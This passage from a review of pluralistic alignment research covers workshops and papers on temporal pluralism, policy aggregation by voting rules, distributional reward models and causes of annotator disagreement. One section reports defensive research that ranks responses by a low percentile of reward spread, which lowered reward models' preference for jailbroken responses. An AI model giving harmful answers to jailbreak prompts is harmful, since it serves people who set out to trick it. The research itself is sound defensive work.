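Two of the papers adapt a model to individual users. PAL infers a new user's preferences from a few comparisons. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* trains a model on many different system messages, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In this case, training for varied preferences did not make the model less helpful to the average user. According to the abstract on Hugging Face, the model outscored Llama 3 8B Instruct on three tests of general helpfulness, by 4.0, 0.1 and 3.0 percentage points.

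Two more papers concern agents that act in an environment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proposes training with a separate score for each objective or person. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) has an agent consider other people's future wellbeing and what they will still be able to do. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), presented as a talk, deals with governance.

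Other papers are mainly conceptual. Lu and Van Kleek (2024), in *Model Plurality*, want a variety of models, not just one model that can express various views. They look for ways to encourage this variety in data, architecture, fine-tuning and the wider market, and for the incentives that keep models alike. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, argues that no single implementation of value pluralism is correct, and that trying to settle on one contradicts pluralism itself. The second claim is too strong, since people can accept several values and still have good reasons to agree on one procedure. Her practical proposal, "value cards" that document how a system handles pluralism, does not depend on that claim.

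The table sorts eleven papers by their main aim. It lists *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* under concepts. It also includes three papers on combining preferences, which the following sections describe.

| Main aim | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adapting to individual users | 2 |
| Training agents with several objectives or people in mind | 2 |
| Governance | 1 |
| Concepts and definitions | 3 |
| Combining preferences through social choice | 3 |
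| Datasets | 0 |

These eleven are not a random sample of the workshop, so the counts are minimums and cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of work was.

### Serving different people at different times

The three forms of pluralism describe how a model responds to a query. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, consider systems that make a series of decisions for the same people. It may be impossible to satisfy everyone with one decision, but later decisions can make up for it. They call it temporal pluralism when a system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times.

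Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends who often eat together. Suppose each friend likes a different cuisine. The simplest standard is that each should get their favourite a fifth of the time, which Klassen and colleagues relate to distributional pluralism. But if the assistant picks a cuisine at random each time, there is a 48% chance that at least one friend never gets their favourite in the first ten dinners. If the friends take turns, each gets their favourite twice. Unlike a random draw, taking turns requires the assistant to remember earlier dinners.

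To score a sequence of decisions, a developer chooses three functions:

- U takes the history so far and gives one number for each person, such as how often they have eaten their favourite cuisine.
- B selects the moments at which to check these numbers, such as after every ten dinners.
- W combines the numbers from all the checks into a single score.

If the checks take place at times t₁ to t_k, and τ_t is the history up to time t, the score is

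W(U(τ_t₁), …, U(τ_t_k))

In the restaurant example, W multiplies all the numbers together. This is a form of Nash welfare that treats each friend at each check as a separate person. Here are three possible schedules for 20 dinners, each of which gives every friend four favourite meals in the end:

| Schedule | Favourite meals after 10 dinners | After 20 dinners | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 32,768 |
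| Somewhat uneven | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 18,432 |
| Two friends wait | 4, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 |

All three schedules would score 1,024 if the developer checked only at the end, and 0 if the developer checked after every dinner. The zero arises because four of the friends have had no favourite meal after the first dinner. The timing of the checks can therefore matter as much as the welfare function. Klassen and colleagues leave the choice of both open and suggest studying how people already take turns and queue.

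They also discuss preferences about order. One diner may want dessert after the main course and another before it. A system that rates each course separately can't represent either preference, so it needs a reward for the whole sequence.

Preferences can also change, and so does the Overton window, which an AI system might help to move. Klassen and colleagues warn that a system trained to satisfy everyone could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike, because similar preferences are easier to satisfy. Freedman's method updates a simulated jury when society's values change, but it would not by itself show whether the system had caused the change.

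The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments, although its authors had earlier trained agents with an explicit memory to meet some similar standards of fairness. Temporal pluralism suits only some decisions. A city can close a street to cars at weekends and open it on weekdays, but it can't alternate between demolishing a building and keeping it. Most chatbot users also don't share a conversation, so a good answer for one user doesn't compensate another user for a bad answer.

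### Applying voting rules to policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) also study a system that acts over time, but they aggregate people's preferences over its whole policy. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state the system might encounter. Everyone faces the same environment but has their own reward function.

A developer could add up the rewards and train the system to maximise the total. However, the total depends on the scale of each person's rewards, and a developer can't learn that scale by watching how people act. Ranking the policies avoids this problem, but there are far too many to list. The paper's experiment, with 243 states and six actions, has about 10^189 policies, even without counting those that choose actions at random.

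Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volume instead of counting policies:

1. They describe each policy by how often it leads the system to be in each state and take each action. These frequencies serve as coordinates, so every policy is a point, and all the policies together fill a many-sided solid called a polytope.
2. A person's expected reward from a policy is a weighted sum of its coordinates.
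3. The person's rank for the policy is the share of the solid's volume that contains policies they like no better. A rank of 0.8 means that they like it at least as much as 80% of all policies.

Rescaling a person's rewards leaves these ranks unchanged. The Borda count then selects the policy with the highest total rank. Under approval voting, a person approves of a policy if its rank reaches a threshold such as 0.9. The "max-quantile" rule selects the policy whose lowest rank from any person is as high as possible.

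Some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, about 37%, for every person. The proof uses the policy at the solid's centre of gravity. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so nobody can rank that policy below 1/e.

Suppose three people must choose among three options, and each person dislikes a different option and is indifferent between the other two. A policy is a lottery over the options. If each option has a probability of one-third, each person likes the result at least as much as 4/9 of all possible lotteries, or 44%. Any other lottery gives somebody's disliked option more than one-third, so no lottery can guarantee everyone a higher rank. With more people and options in the same pattern, the figure falls towards 37%. The paper's own example, in which each person likes a different option, allows a higher guarantee,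 so it doesn't show that the bound is the best possible. The guarantee is modest, since a person could still prefer most other policies, but the max-quantile rule often produces a much better result.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Warehouses left alone become risky and then have incidents, and each person cares about only some of the warehouses. The table shows averages over ten simulations. A Gini index of 0 means everyone does equally well relative to their own best and worst outcomes. Higher Nash welfare is better.

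| Rule | Gini, five people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, ten people with random warehouses | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
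| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The rank-based rules did better on both measures. With ten people, the max-quantile rule gave the most equal outcomes, while the Borda count gave slightly higher Nash welfare.

The comparison disadvantages the two rules that use rewards directly, because the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor that could be up to 40 times larger for one person than for another. A simpler way to remove this distortion would be to rescale each person's results from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best before adding them up. The experiment did not include that method, so it shows the danger of incomparable scales but not that ranks are the best remedy.

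Ranks based on volume also depend on how the developer describes the available actions. Suppose one person wants A and another wants B. The max-quantile rule gives each option 50%. If the developer lists A twice under different names, the rule gives the two copies a combined 71%, because most lotteries now favour A and an even split ranks low for A's supporter. The Borda count in RLHF has a similar weakness when a model generates repeated responses.

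Alamdari and colleagues proved that some of the rules are hard to compute in general, including approval voting with any threshold above 7/8. In the experiment, sampling random policies took up to two hours, and each rule then took less than ten minutes to compute. They say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will require better algorithms. A language model can produce far more texts than that, so the method is currently better suited to planning problems such as inspections than to chatbots.

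### How large a part social choice played

The workshop included social choice from the start, with at least two papers on it besides *Policy Aggregation*. Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024), the subject of a contributed talk, connects social choice with learning theory. In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi and colleagues (2024) propose ranking one option above another only when enough people agree. In the street example, a developer who tolerated 20% dissent could rank B above C, since 80 of the 100 residents prefer it. The other two pairs split 55 to 45, so the developer would not rank A against either B or C. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but it shows where the residents disagree.

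Three papers out of at least 44 is a small share, though others may also have used voting theory. The author list also suggests that social choice theory was not central to the field. Jared Moore and Yejin Choi, who co-wrote the paper by Sorensen and colleagues, also co-wrote four of the 42 listed papers. None of the twelve people who wrote the social choice position paper contributed to any of them. One reason may be that they had their own series of meetings, which began in Berkeley and included one in Santiago de Compostela two months earlier.

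*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* cites the two position papers side by side as work on serving several stakeholders, and *Policy Aggregation* cites both as part of the literature on pluralistic alignment, so the division was not one of intellectual hostility. Social choice was a minority subject at the workshop, but it was represented on stage.

### From Vancouver to Seoul

The second workshop took place nineteen months later, at ICML in Seoul on 11 July 2026. In the meantime, pluralistic alignment entered the main programme of NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic and Collective Alignment* (2025) lists the part of a tutorial on human–AI alignment that Gordon taught there in December 2025. The conference also included work by Halpern and colleagues on calibrated sets of reward models. A workshop on human feedback in July 2025 covered related topics.

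*Pluralistic Alignment @ ICML 2026 Workshop* (2026) also lists nine organisers. Four of them, Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Dongyeop Kang and Amy Zhang, had organised the first workshop. Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang, both authors of the roadmap, joined them; the first workshop had only one roadmap author among its organisers. Gordon became an invited speaker, as did Kasirzadeh, whose 2024 paper questioned whether the field could agree on a single kind of pluralism. The other invited speakers were Alice Oh of KAIST, a South Korean university, and Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia.

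The programme had four 45-minute keynotes, a panel discussion and 90 minutes of posters. Unlike in 2024, it had no separate slot for talks on papers. Submissions could be four to eight pages long and could include work in progress and policy papers. At least three reviewers were to read each one without knowing who wrote it. The organisers did not say how many submissions there were, but the volume was high enough that they required every paper to have an author willing to review others.

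Their call for papers suggests 14 topics in six areas: philosophy, machine learning, human–computer interaction, social science, policy and applications. The topics include methods of reaching consensus and combining preferences, and democratic processes for incorporating values into AI. The call names neither social choice theory nor Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism, and it invites new definitions and frameworks. ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* similarly describes an interest in established forms of governance and consensus-building. The organisers therefore wanted more than papers filling in the 2024 roadmap, which two of the organisers had helped to write. However, a call for papers does not show what researchers submitted.

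### The spread to other conferences

Researchers in language processing and computer vision have since organised workshops with similar aims. PlurVA-LLM's *The First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* (2026) describes a meeting planned for 10 November 2026 in Hengqin, China, as part of the AACL conference on computational linguistics. In its shared task, teams test models on the same questions, including everyday dilemmas from China, dilemmas from Indonesia that draw on Pancasila (the country's five founding principles), and value judgments from Sri Lanka in English and Sinhala. Another part of the task tests whether a model aligned with one country's values can adapt to another's instead of defaulting to a generic norm.

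This moves the emphasis from disagreement within a population to differences between countries. It also creates the familiar risk that a model will match a national framework but misrepresent the people in that country who reject it.

The PANDORA Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) invited papers on disagreement among annotators for a workshop at EMNLP, another language-processing conference, in Budapest in October 2026. *Multimodal Alignment for a Pluralistic Society* extends the subject to models that handle images and focuses on cultural and geographical diversity. These meetings are good evidence that the term has spread beyond the group that introduced it, but a workshop on cultural adaptation may define it differently from Sorensen and colleagues.

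### What workshop papers reveal about influence

The Seoul workshop posts its papers online, but they are non-archival, which means they do not count as formal publications. Authors can present early ideas and later submit the same work to a conference or journal. Acceptance shows that reviewers found a paper relevant and good enough to discuss, but not that anyone has used the idea or that the workshop caused the research.

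Counting such papers can also exaggerate the amount of new work. Chen and colleagues presented versions of PAL at five NeurIPS workshops and two ICML workshops in 2024, so a survey of workshops could count one project seven times. Two of the five, the pluralistic alignment workshop and NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), took place in Vancouver on 14 December. Maarten Sap helped organise both, and SoLaR's other organisers included Choi and Jiang. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences* was also in the main NeurIPS conference, so its influence can't be credited to the workshop alone. PlurVA-LLM has an archival track for papers that count as publications, but its *Call for Papers* (2026) also invites work that has already appeared elsewhere.

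Later citations are better evidence of influence, provided that one checks what the work is cited for. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* for the point that a spread of responses that is pluralistic today may not be so later. It adds that, similarly, a scoring guide that is pluralistic for one group of evaluators may not be for another, and it leaves the question open. So the workshop paper reached other researchers and gave them a useful problem. But the citation is about changing values, not the central proposal of Klassen and colleagues, which was that a system should satisfy different people in turn.

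## The workshops on models of human feedback

Two ICML workshops called "Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment", held in Vienna on 26 July 2024 and in Vancouver on 18 July 2025, addressed the question of what must be true of people for their choices to reveal what they value. Researchers can ask this before they ask how to combine people's preferences.

According to ICML's *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, the first workshop's premise was that most alignment methods rely on doubtful assumptions about human feedback, and that researchers had mostly neglected these assumptions. One of its seven organisers, Lirong Xia of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, works on computational social choice, which studies voting rules with the tools of computer science. Another, Harshit Sikchi (2024), announced three questions for discussion: how to model human feedback, how to learn from diverse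 feedback, and how to align a system when the model of the human is wrong. The speakers were Ariel Procaccia, who co-wrote *Policy Aggregation*; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote *Distributional Preference Learning*; Tracy Liu of Tsinghua University; and David Lindner of Google DeepMind.

Thomas Kleine Buening was the only one of the 2025 workshop's six organisers who had also organised the first. In his announcement, Kleine Buening (2025) added a question about learning from AI-generated feedback. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* lists talks by Matthew Luebbers on human–robot teams, Gillian Hadfield on alignment as a social matter, Natasha Jaques on personalisation and pluralistic alignment, and Valentina Pyatkin on the limits of preferences. Many of the roughly 60 posters were about training algorithms, not people.

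The calls for papers from the ICML 2024 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment and its 2025 successor both list computational social choice, behavioural economics and cognitive science as topics. The pluralistic alignment workshop's 2026 call does not name computational social choice.

There seems to have been no third workshop. Neither *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) nor the programme that NeurIPS (2026) announced for December lists one. ICML received 247 proposals for 44 places, and the lists do not show whether anyone proposed a third workshop, so its absence need not mean that interest had faded.

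### What has to be true of people

In the ICML 2026 position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues set out three conditions under which an annotator's choice measures a preference. Annotators must share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist over time, and answer questions that do not distort those views. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response meet these conditions, but that questions of value often do not.

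Common methods make at least four assumptions about people, and each can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| People choose rationally | Describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate or its 10% mortality rate leads to different choices |
| The population is uniform | Annotators want different things from an answer |
| People answer honestly | An annotator ranks a strong rival last to help her favourite |
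| Answers are stable | Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were close to random |

The organisers of the Vienna workshop named the first two. Honesty is a problem because, under idealised conditions, reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting.

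Their example of a college-admissions chatbot shows how wrongly assuming a uniform population misleads a reward model. Suppose that 80% of users come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the Pell Grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is then worth

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units

to the average user. But only 20% of users choose the answer that mentions it, so the Bradley–Terry model scores that answer lower than one without it, by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Collecting more comparisons from the same population would only make this figure more precise.

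### Distributional preference learning

The reward model never receives the hidden context, which can include the users' income, the day someone answered, the instructions they followed, and lapses of judgment. If z is the hidden context, a response y has utility u(y, z), and the comparisons show only how often one response's utility exceeds another's as z varies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, reward learning still ranks responses by their average utility if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response. The ranking can go wrong when some responses divide people more than others do.

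They tested this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number to everyone. The rest are worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, and option 0.6 is worth 0.6. But option 0.9 wins only 50% of its comparisons, while option 0.6 wins 70%, so ordinary reward learning gives the worse option the higher score.

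In one version of distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response instead of a single score. The chance that y beats y′ is then

P(y beats y′) = Φ((μ − μ′) / √(σ² + σ′²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t. Training adjusts the means and spreads to fit the recorded choices. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the spread need not be bell-shaped. In the simulation, the method correctly estimated wide spreads for the options above 0.8.

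The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. In one half, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. When developers merge the halves, the annotators' instructions become hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured its effect by

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

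A low r² means that much of the variation in scores comes from something other than the text. With the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the merged data. The method detected the mixture without labels identifying the two halves.

They then used the spreads to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Suppose a refusal has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful but useful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The first percentile is about −2.7 for the harmful answer and −0.2 for the refusal, so a developer who ranks responses by this percentile will choose the refusal, even though its mean is lower.

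The next table shows how often each reward model, trained on the merged data, preferred the jailbroken response to a safe one. It also shows how often the model agreed with annotators about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
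| Mean and spread, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the cautious ranking, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked responses by mean score. The result is still useful because cautious ranking nearly halved the preference for jailbroken responses while lowering accuracy by two points. However, the researchers tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them. The hidden context was also a difference between two sets of instructions, which is easier to interpret than a difference between people's values.

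The same caution would harm the low-income students in the college example. Mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit worse for most users, so that answer has worse low percentiles than one that leaves the grant out. Ranking by a low percentile is sensible when the people who object to a response are pointing out a danger, but not when a minority badly needs the response and others find it slightly annoying. Siththaranjan and colleagues also advise developers to read the responses with the widest spreads, which would give them a chance to notice the grant.

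### Why annotators disagree

An estimated spread does not explain why people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the reasons in two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response in 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The datasets' creators had previously published only combined labels, and the standard version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments.

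They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or called it a tie. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Members of the team then read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

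| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
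| Errors | Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes and interpretations influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, contrary to the usual assumption that disagreement is noise.

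They presented the study at the first pluralistic alignment workshop, and then as a poster at the main ICML conference on 17 July 2025. The next day Pyatkin, a co-author of the study, spoke at the human-feedback workshop. In *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin said that divergence often comes from "pluralistic viewpoints" rather than annotators' errors.

That phrase is broad. The most common cause of disagreement in both datasets was length, and a developer can handle that by letting users choose shorter answers, without a theory of conflicting values. Disagreements about safety and refusals are closer to what Sorensen and colleagues had in mind, but HelpSteer2 contained few of them. The researchers also inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, and their own labels agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

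### Whether reward models detect disagreement

Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when people agree on the better one and close together when they don't. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the majority's labels and measured each model's confidence in the response it scored higher. On MultiPref, average confidence was 79% when annotators agreed and 80% when they diverged. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%. Training on everyone's labels lowered the MultiPref model's confidence on both kinds of pair, but the model still didn't separate them.

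Their method also predicts a mean and a spread for each response. Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, it learns from ties and from the strength of each preference, and it accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses similarly. The model predicts a tie when the difference between two scores is below 0.5, a slight preference between 0.5 and 1.5, and a strong preference at 1.5 or above.

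Suppose the mean difference is 0.2. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts ties 64% of the time and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts strong preferences for one response 26% of the time and for the other 20%. Data on ties and preference strength therefore help the model distinguish indifference from conflict, which is hard to do with only a record of winners.

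In the next table, accuracy is how often the reward model ranked the response an annotator chose above the other one. Detection is the chance that the model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair with high agreement, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | Detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
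| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean and spread | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and spread | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 ratings | not tested | not tested | 66% | 0.65 |

The new method detects disagreement without losing accuracy, whereas the older one predicted choices in MultiPref barely better than guessing. But even the best detection score is modest, so a developer who used the method to remove divisive pairs would miss many and discard some that people agreed on.

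A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for the ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings often form clusters or opposite poles instead of varying slightly around a mean. If half of the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the mean of 3 matches none of their ratings. The paper's reward model can predict distributions with several peaks, and it did so more often where people disagreed more.

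Language models that judge other models' answers have a similar fault. In MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators diverged and 73% of pairs where they largely agreed. When a request was unclear, a judge scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked the user to clarify 6.9. This favours Overton-style answers without good reason, since asking what the user meant is often just as sensible.

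### Labels that do not reflect opposing views

The pluralistic alignment workshops mainly address what a model should do when people disagree. The human-feedback workshops start with how the feedback arose, which can change what the model should do. The two kinds of workshop overlap, and *Selective Preference Aggregation* appeared at both.

Suppose 100 annotators compare a broad expansion of car-free streets (A) with no change (C). Twenty firmly favour A, and the other 80 have no opinion and choose at random. On average, A wins 60 to 40. A distributionally pluralistic model that matched these labels would answer C 40% of the time, although none of the annotators prefers C.

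Asking the same people again would help expose the problem, because the 20 would repeat their choices and many of the 80 would not. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed in 18.6% of cases. Some close verdicts would change whichever annotators they removed, but they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it would not average out.

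Someone who chooses inconsistently may still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests another explanation for inconsistency, that the annotator's state at the time affects the label. That state would be hidden context that varies within one person, so recording the annotator's name would not reveal it.

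Repeating questions also doesn't reveal when annotators understand the task differently. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and their labels will look like a conflict of values. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, whereas a separate reward model for each annotator would preserve it.

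## Objections to making AI represent people's existing values

The three forms of pluralism and the voting rules of social choice theory both start from what people already prefer or believe, though they handle disagreement differently. Several critics think this is the wrong place to start.

### Preferences as the wrong material

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the dominant approach to alignment as "preferentist". On this approach, preferences adequately represent human values, and an aligned system satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. Their argument against it runs roughly as follows:

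1. A preference records that someone puts one option above another, but not why.
2. People form preferences from reasons, values and social norms, and the results change with context and over time.
3. Some preferences are incomplete or morally unacceptable, so developers need some other standard to decide which ones a system should act on.
4. Therefore preferences are evidence of what matters to people, but not what a system should aim at.

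For example, suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers only measure enjoyment, so a developer who relies on them alone to decide what the model should do ignores the law and the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto here. They add that RLHF often doesn't collect personal preferences, because annotators judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

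In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. They collected the papers through citations of four influential works, including the InstructGPT paper, so the sample probably overrepresents research on preference training.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its role. A good assistant, for instance, admits uncertainty about what its user wants, respects the user's values and refuses to harm others. They propose a contractualist approach for systems that affect many people, in which those people negotiate the standards. This would produce many systems with different rules rather than one that maximises the satisfaction of humanity's preferences.

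The obvious difficulty is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow rules people would hypothetically agree to, and that people can use separate systems when one person's choice barely affects others. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on how to compare everyone's preferences. This is plausible for some rules. For example, residents who disagree about car-free streets could still agree that the council's planning assistant must not invent traffic figures.

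Hypothetical agreement is less useful for decisions about the streets themselves. If nothing changes until everyone agrees, the 20% who want no change lose nothing by rejecting every proposal. Whoever builds a simulated negotiation has to choose an assumption about what happens when talks fail.

The best defence of pluralistic alignment is that much of it doesn't depend on preferences. An answer can enter the Overton window because of the evidence for it, and a response can explain the reasons behind each view. A steerable model can argue from a value or a school of thought. Distributional pluralism is more vulnerable to the objection, but only when someone uses the share of people who hold each view to give advice or make decisions, rather than just to predict survey results.

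The objection also applies to axiomatic aggregation when people vote for what they want for themselves. But people can also vote on standards, as when the three evaluators judged whether an output was safe and helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list social choice among the fields that a contractualist theory should draw on, so their proposal does more to change what people vote on than to remove the need for a voting rule.

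### A floor beneath representation

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a position paper at the Seoul workshop, argue that the trouble lies in the preferences themselves:

1. Large populations hold values that harm people or help to keep bad institutions in place.
2. A model that represents these values faithfully will turn them into fluent advice, which helps them persist.
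3. Developers can check some standards against something other than public approval.
4. Therefore developers should make models meet those standards first, and let them adapt to people's values only within that limit.

Their evidence for the first premise is uneven. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable. These figures measure values. They also cite the 68% of Europeans who agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but someone who hates corruption could agree with that.

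The floor has four parts:

| Part | What it requires of a model | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Solving the user's actual problem | Real outcomes, on a measure chosen in advance |
| Factual accuracy | Getting facts right | Tests of calibration and forecasting |
| Honesty | Avoiding statements that the model's own probabilities mark as false or misleading | Whether its stated confidence matches those probabilities |
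| Lawfulness | Refusing to help with bribery, fabricated evidence and similar abuses | How predictably and impersonally institutions apply rules |

Competence is the goal, and the other three are constraints on how a model may pursue it. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits to persuade a patient to take it, even if doing so would improve the patient's health. If a law requires the model to leave something out, as the European "right to be forgotten" does, it should omit as little as the law allows and disclose the omission where it can. If a law requires the model to endorse a falsehood, no response satisfies the floor, and the developer must obey the law or leave the market.

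Kazeev and Phan welcome pluralism above the floor. They think models should adapt their language and conventions to the user, and present a range of views on trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation. The car-free streets question also falls above the floor.

They address who would set the floor by proposing that developers publish each version with reasons, and that affected communities, researchers and regulators be able to challenge it. They think this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern such standards in practice. However, the right to challenge the floor doesn't include the right to change it, and they don't say who would rule on a challenge.

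The floor also seems too weak for its purpose. Kazeev and Phan want it to stop models from endorsing domestic violence and caste segregation, and they cite hostility to same-sex relationships as a majority view that a model should not simply adopt. But physical punishment of children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a country can apply a law against same-sex relationships predictably and to everyone. An accurate model must report the harm these practices do, but it need not conclude that they are wrong. Kazeev and Phan say that views on gender roles have no external benchmark, which by their own test is a reason to count them among the legitimate trade-offs. To exclude such views, the floor would need a further standard, such as human rights, and people would have to argue about what that standard includes.

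Sorensen and colleagues already allow developers to limit which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt and which distribution it reproduces. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge this, so the disagreement is mainly about whether such limits come first or serve as exceptions. Their objection matters most for distributional pluralism, which can turn a population's prejudices into advice, and less for Overton and steerable pluralism, which they accept above the floor. But a clearly labelled, accurate simulation of a prejudiced population would arguably satisfy the accuracy requirement.

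Axiomatic aggregation is fully open to the objection that people's existing values may include prejudices. Arrow's unanimity condition, for example, requires the collective ranking to follow a unanimous preference even when that preference is a prejudice. A developer can solve this by removing options that fall below a minimum standard before the vote, in which case that standard determines which options the voting rule can choose from.

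Kazeev and Phan also criticise the contractualist alternative, because negotiators who hold harmful values may write them into the agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreements that nobody could reasonably reject. This standard partly answers the criticism, because the victims of a harmful practice could reasonably reject an agreement that allowed it, but it protects only people whose objections the negotiators have to consider.

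### Values without a common scale

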